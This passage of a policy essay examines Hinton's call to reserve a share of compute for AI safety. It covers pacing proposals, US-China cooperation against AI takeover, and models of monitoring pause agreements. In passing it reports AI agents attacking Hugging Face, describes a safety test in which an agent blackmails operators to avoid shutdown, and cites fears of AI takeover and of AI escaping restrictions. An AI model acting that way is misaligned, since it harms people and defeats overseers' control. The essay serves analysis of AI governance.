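State laws so far deal mainly with disclosure and oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). None of these laws requires companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies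 first put audited compute figures in the frameworks SB 53 already requires, and later move them to financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

The federal government has gone no further on compute. Amodei describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Those steps concern access, not how companies use their chips. His own outline for a federal law does not include a safety compute share. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve.

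### Slowing down and reserving a share

Amodei first called for pacing on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that capability must advance more slowly so prevention can keep up. His two reasons are that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, with similarly bad aims, could take over computers across the internet. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, then has companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seeks coordination with authoritarian governments.

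Hinton called the warning sensible in his ABC Radio interview, according to Wood, but he went further than Amodei. He said that nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them until someone solves that problem. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and in his November essay he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both men have changed their minds about timing. In 2023 Hinton dismissed a pause as unrealistic, and Amodei still thinks that slowing down made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the limited ones of the day.

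Reserving a third of compute for safety is a different policy from slowing down. It slows progress only if a company takes the compute from capability research rather than from its customers, and in Gan's model the delay is then about five months.

A slowdown need not give safety researchers any more chips, because a waiting period does not oblige a company to use the time for safety. In his November essay, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company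 kept it up throughout.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on compute for capabilities as about equal to a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

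Pacing is also harder to define than a share of computing power. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" or how anyone would enforce it. Hinton's figure of a third at least gives legislators a number to start from, though the law would still have to define safety research and specify the total computing power. Amodei says the question for any slowdown was always what people would do with the extra time. Hinton's answer since 2024 has been experiments, and a government that wanted a slowdown and experiments would have to require both.

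## Why he expects rival countries to cooperate against AI takeover

A US law on safety compute would not bind companies in China, and American companies would object to a rule that their Chinese rivals didn't have to follow. Hinton's plan therefore needs some cooperation between rival governments. In 2023 he said that China would carry on developing AI if the United States stopped. By June 2024 he was more hopeful about cooperation, at least on preventing AI takeover. "None of these countries want super intelligence to take over," he told BNN Bloomberg. "And that will force them to coordinate."

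The argument has three premises:

1. No government wants AI to take control from it.
2. A takeover that began in one country would threaten all the others.
3. Rivals can cooperate against a danger they share while they compete over other things.

Hinton made this argument in a keynote speech about the risk of AI takeover in Shanghai, China, on July 26, 2025 (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He did not expect countries to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they use AI against each other in these areas. But he thought they could form a "network of institutions" to develop highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people", according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*.

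The first premise is hard to dispute, and a dictator has as much to lose as an elected leader. The second is plausible because software crosses borders easily. The problem is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Countries that share a danger can cooperate, but each would also like the others to make the sacrifices, so a shared interest does not "force" them to cooperate.

### The Cold War comparison

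Hinton cites US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In Shanghai he mentioned the two countries' work on non-proliferation, which aimed to keep the weapons from spreading to other countries. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* quotes him citing arms control agreements and saying that his "one hope" is for the United States and China to recognize that "we're all in the same boat". Arms control is the closer parallel because it limited what the superpowers could build themselves, as an agreement on AI would, whereas they gave up little by keeping nuclear weapons from others.

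Bitter rivals have accepted limits and inspections when they feared the same catastrophe. Gan (2026) says in *Agreements Have a Clock* that cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and a deal between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. In one respect, AI takeover is an even better candidate for cooperation than nuclear war, because the country that started it would lose control too.

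The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other respects. Everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb does, but no AI has ever taken over a country. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers. Russia Matters argues that regulating AI will require intrusive monitoring and frequent rule changes, both difficult in a cold war. Gan also cites research arguing that arms control is rare, even among countries that would benefit, because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's defenses.

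### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

In Shanghai, Hinton said he hoped for an international community to study safety techniques, according to GMT8 Press' *Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton* (2025). Rival countries would join much more readily if they could share methods for keeping AI from wanting control without revealing how to make it more intelligent.

Countries could probably share some safety methods without revealing how to make models more intelligent. Suppose American researchers write a test in which an AI agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail them. They could give Chinese researchers the scenario and the scoring rules without disclosing anything about how American models are trained. A Chinese company might spoil the test by training its model to pass, but that wouldn't make the model more intelligent.

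Safety and capability are harder to separate in the experiments where OpenAI's Superalignment team used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A method that gets a stronger model to do its best work under weak supervision would help people direct systems more intelligent than themselves. It would also help a developer get more useful work out of its models, so a government that shared the method would be giving away capability.

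Rival countries may find it hard to cooperate on Hinton's own goal of giving AI "maternal instincts." In November 2026 he told the American interview program *Firing Line* that companies now train AI to be very intelligent and obsessed with getting rewards, and that this will not produce systems that care about people. In 观察者网's Chinese translation of the interview, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he also says that there is very little research on how to do better. If AI that cares about people needs different training from the start, a country might have to reveal much of its training process to share the method. No one has developed such a method yet, so this remains untested.

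Capability spillover, the progress in capability that safety research produces as a by-product, weakens the premise further. When rivals share research, spillover helps the follower most, since the leader already has the capability it gives away. A leading country would therefore have reason to share its tests but keep its training methods secret. Sharing tests would still be useful, but training methods are what Hinton most wants researchers to find.

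### When a government thinks it can keep control

A government can oppose AI takeover and still race if it believes that its own AI will stay under control. Hinton told *Firing Line* that politicians have not grasped the danger, and in October he said that Donald Trump understands "almost nothing" about AI, according to Constantin. Even a government that does see the danger may put it second. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes falling behind as a loss that governments regard as certain and immediate, while catastrophe is only probable and lies in the future. A government might then race out of caution, to avoid the loss it considers certain.

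*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) replies that racing is in nobody's interest. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed, while the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. The main reason to race is to stop an adversary from gaining such an advantage, and cooperation could do that too. This is persuasive if the rival is willing to cooperate, but a government that expects its rival to race regardless faces a different choice.

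Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when restraint can last without anyone to enforce it. They model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to advance its AI, from not at all to a maximum speed. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. Whenever the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

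If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the stable outcome is for both to hold back. In between, either outcome can be stable, so what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do. Hinton's word "force" fits only the high-risk case. In the middle range, governments would have to persuade each other that they will hold back.

The model also gives a threshold. Starting level with each other and with safety, the two companies do better by holding back than by racing when

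disaster risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both companies race. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the risk has to be at least 10 percent a year for the companies to hold back. Hinton has called a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, or about 1 percent a year, not unreasonable. Profit-seeking companies that accepted his figure would still race in this example. Governments should need less persuading, because the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if the players also care about harm to society.

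Faster safety progress lowers the threshold. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, a risk of 2 percent a year would be enough. This supports Hinton's wider plan, because research that made AI safer could also make restraint easier to agree on. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable however close safety progress comes to full speed. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

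### Detecting a secret advance

In his paper, Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research, and he examines their incentives to cheat. Each would gain from the pause, but would gain more if it secretly advanced and the other did nothing. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

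Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own research and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. This is encouraging for Hinton because inspectors don't need to catch every secret project, but at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

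The time available to respond to a secret project shrinks as the pause goes on. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. One started a year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7. Detecting such a project in time takes more and more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

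| Gan's assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Two months' delay before a country can respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

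The last row supports Hinton's idea of joint safety research, which would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. But Gan assumes that safety research does not speed up capability gains. If shared research also helped the follower catch up, the agreement would gain less than the extra 6.6 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself, so the dates are illustrative. More generally, an agreement that is safe when countries sign it may not stay safe. The response time shrinks because compute grows, so a limit on new chips would help an agreement last.

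Greater danger does not always make agreement easier. In his main example, Gan assumes that an open race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. When he instead uses the 80 percent from his full simulation, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to resume research doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

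### Getting there before China

Many people in the AI industry reach the opposite conclusion to Hinton. They argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence, it should be a company that cares about safety, and that such a company must keep going in case China builds it first. In his November 2026 interview, Hinton was not convinced by Anthropic's version of this argument, though Kennedy does not report a detailed rebuttal.

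Hinton's other remarks suggest a reply to this argument, which assumes that the careful company could control what it built. He told *Firing Line* that he doesn't expect people to keep control of systems much more intelligent than themselves, because such systems will find a way around any restriction. If he is right, it matters little which country builds the first one, unless someone has found out how to make it care about people.

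Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the ground that it would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. That argument is stronger when the fear is of what a government would do with an AI it could control. American and Chinese interests conflict over that danger, and Hinton's argument about takeover does not address it.

How much it would help depends on how China keeps up. In Gan's scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower loses that source, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. If the leader spent those 12 months on safety research, it would use up its lead but cut the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length would do only slightly better, cutting it to 27 percent.

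A required safety share looks better than a pause here. If only the leader gave 25 percent of its compute to safety and 5 percent to capability research, the worldwide chance would fall to 41 percent, and the leader would still finish first. The AI Futures Project proposes the same split for US companies. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk rose too high would raise the worldwide chance to 97 percent. Most of the delay would come late, when the follower's AI was also highly capable and less safe.

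So a country might benefit from something like Hinton's rule even if its rival refused to adopt one. But all these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause would leave the chance of catastrophe at 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

### What scientists and governments have tried

On October 13, 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter calling for a global organization that would write standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures, according to Constantin. This is a much narrower request than a ban on superintelligence or a required share of computing power for safety, so governments should find it easier to accept. But Hinton doesn't expect countries to cooperate on hacking, and a government that builds hacking tools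 for its own spies may not want to report that one escaped.

The AI Futures Project had published a far more ambitious proposal in July, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would happen only in audited facilities.

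Research would also be transparent, so the two countries would not have to separate safety methods from capability methods. However, the country that is behind could learn from the leader's work. If the countries became equally capable, and a 12-month lead were enough to be decisive, Gan's agreement would hold only until month 12.4. To last the planned 60 months, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in his main example, or slower growth in compute.

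Official contacts have not come close to this. China has favored a new international institution. Sixth Tone reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference where Hinton spoke. The organization now exists and is based in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of AI safety talks.

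In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of "common goals and common threats", which is close to Hinton's argument, though the talks left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

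An incident channel could warn one country that the other had lost control of a model, without requiring either to slow down or reveal its methods. That makes it a plausible first step, but only weak evidence that the same governments would accept limits on their own AI. On November 17 the next round of talks was still due, and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
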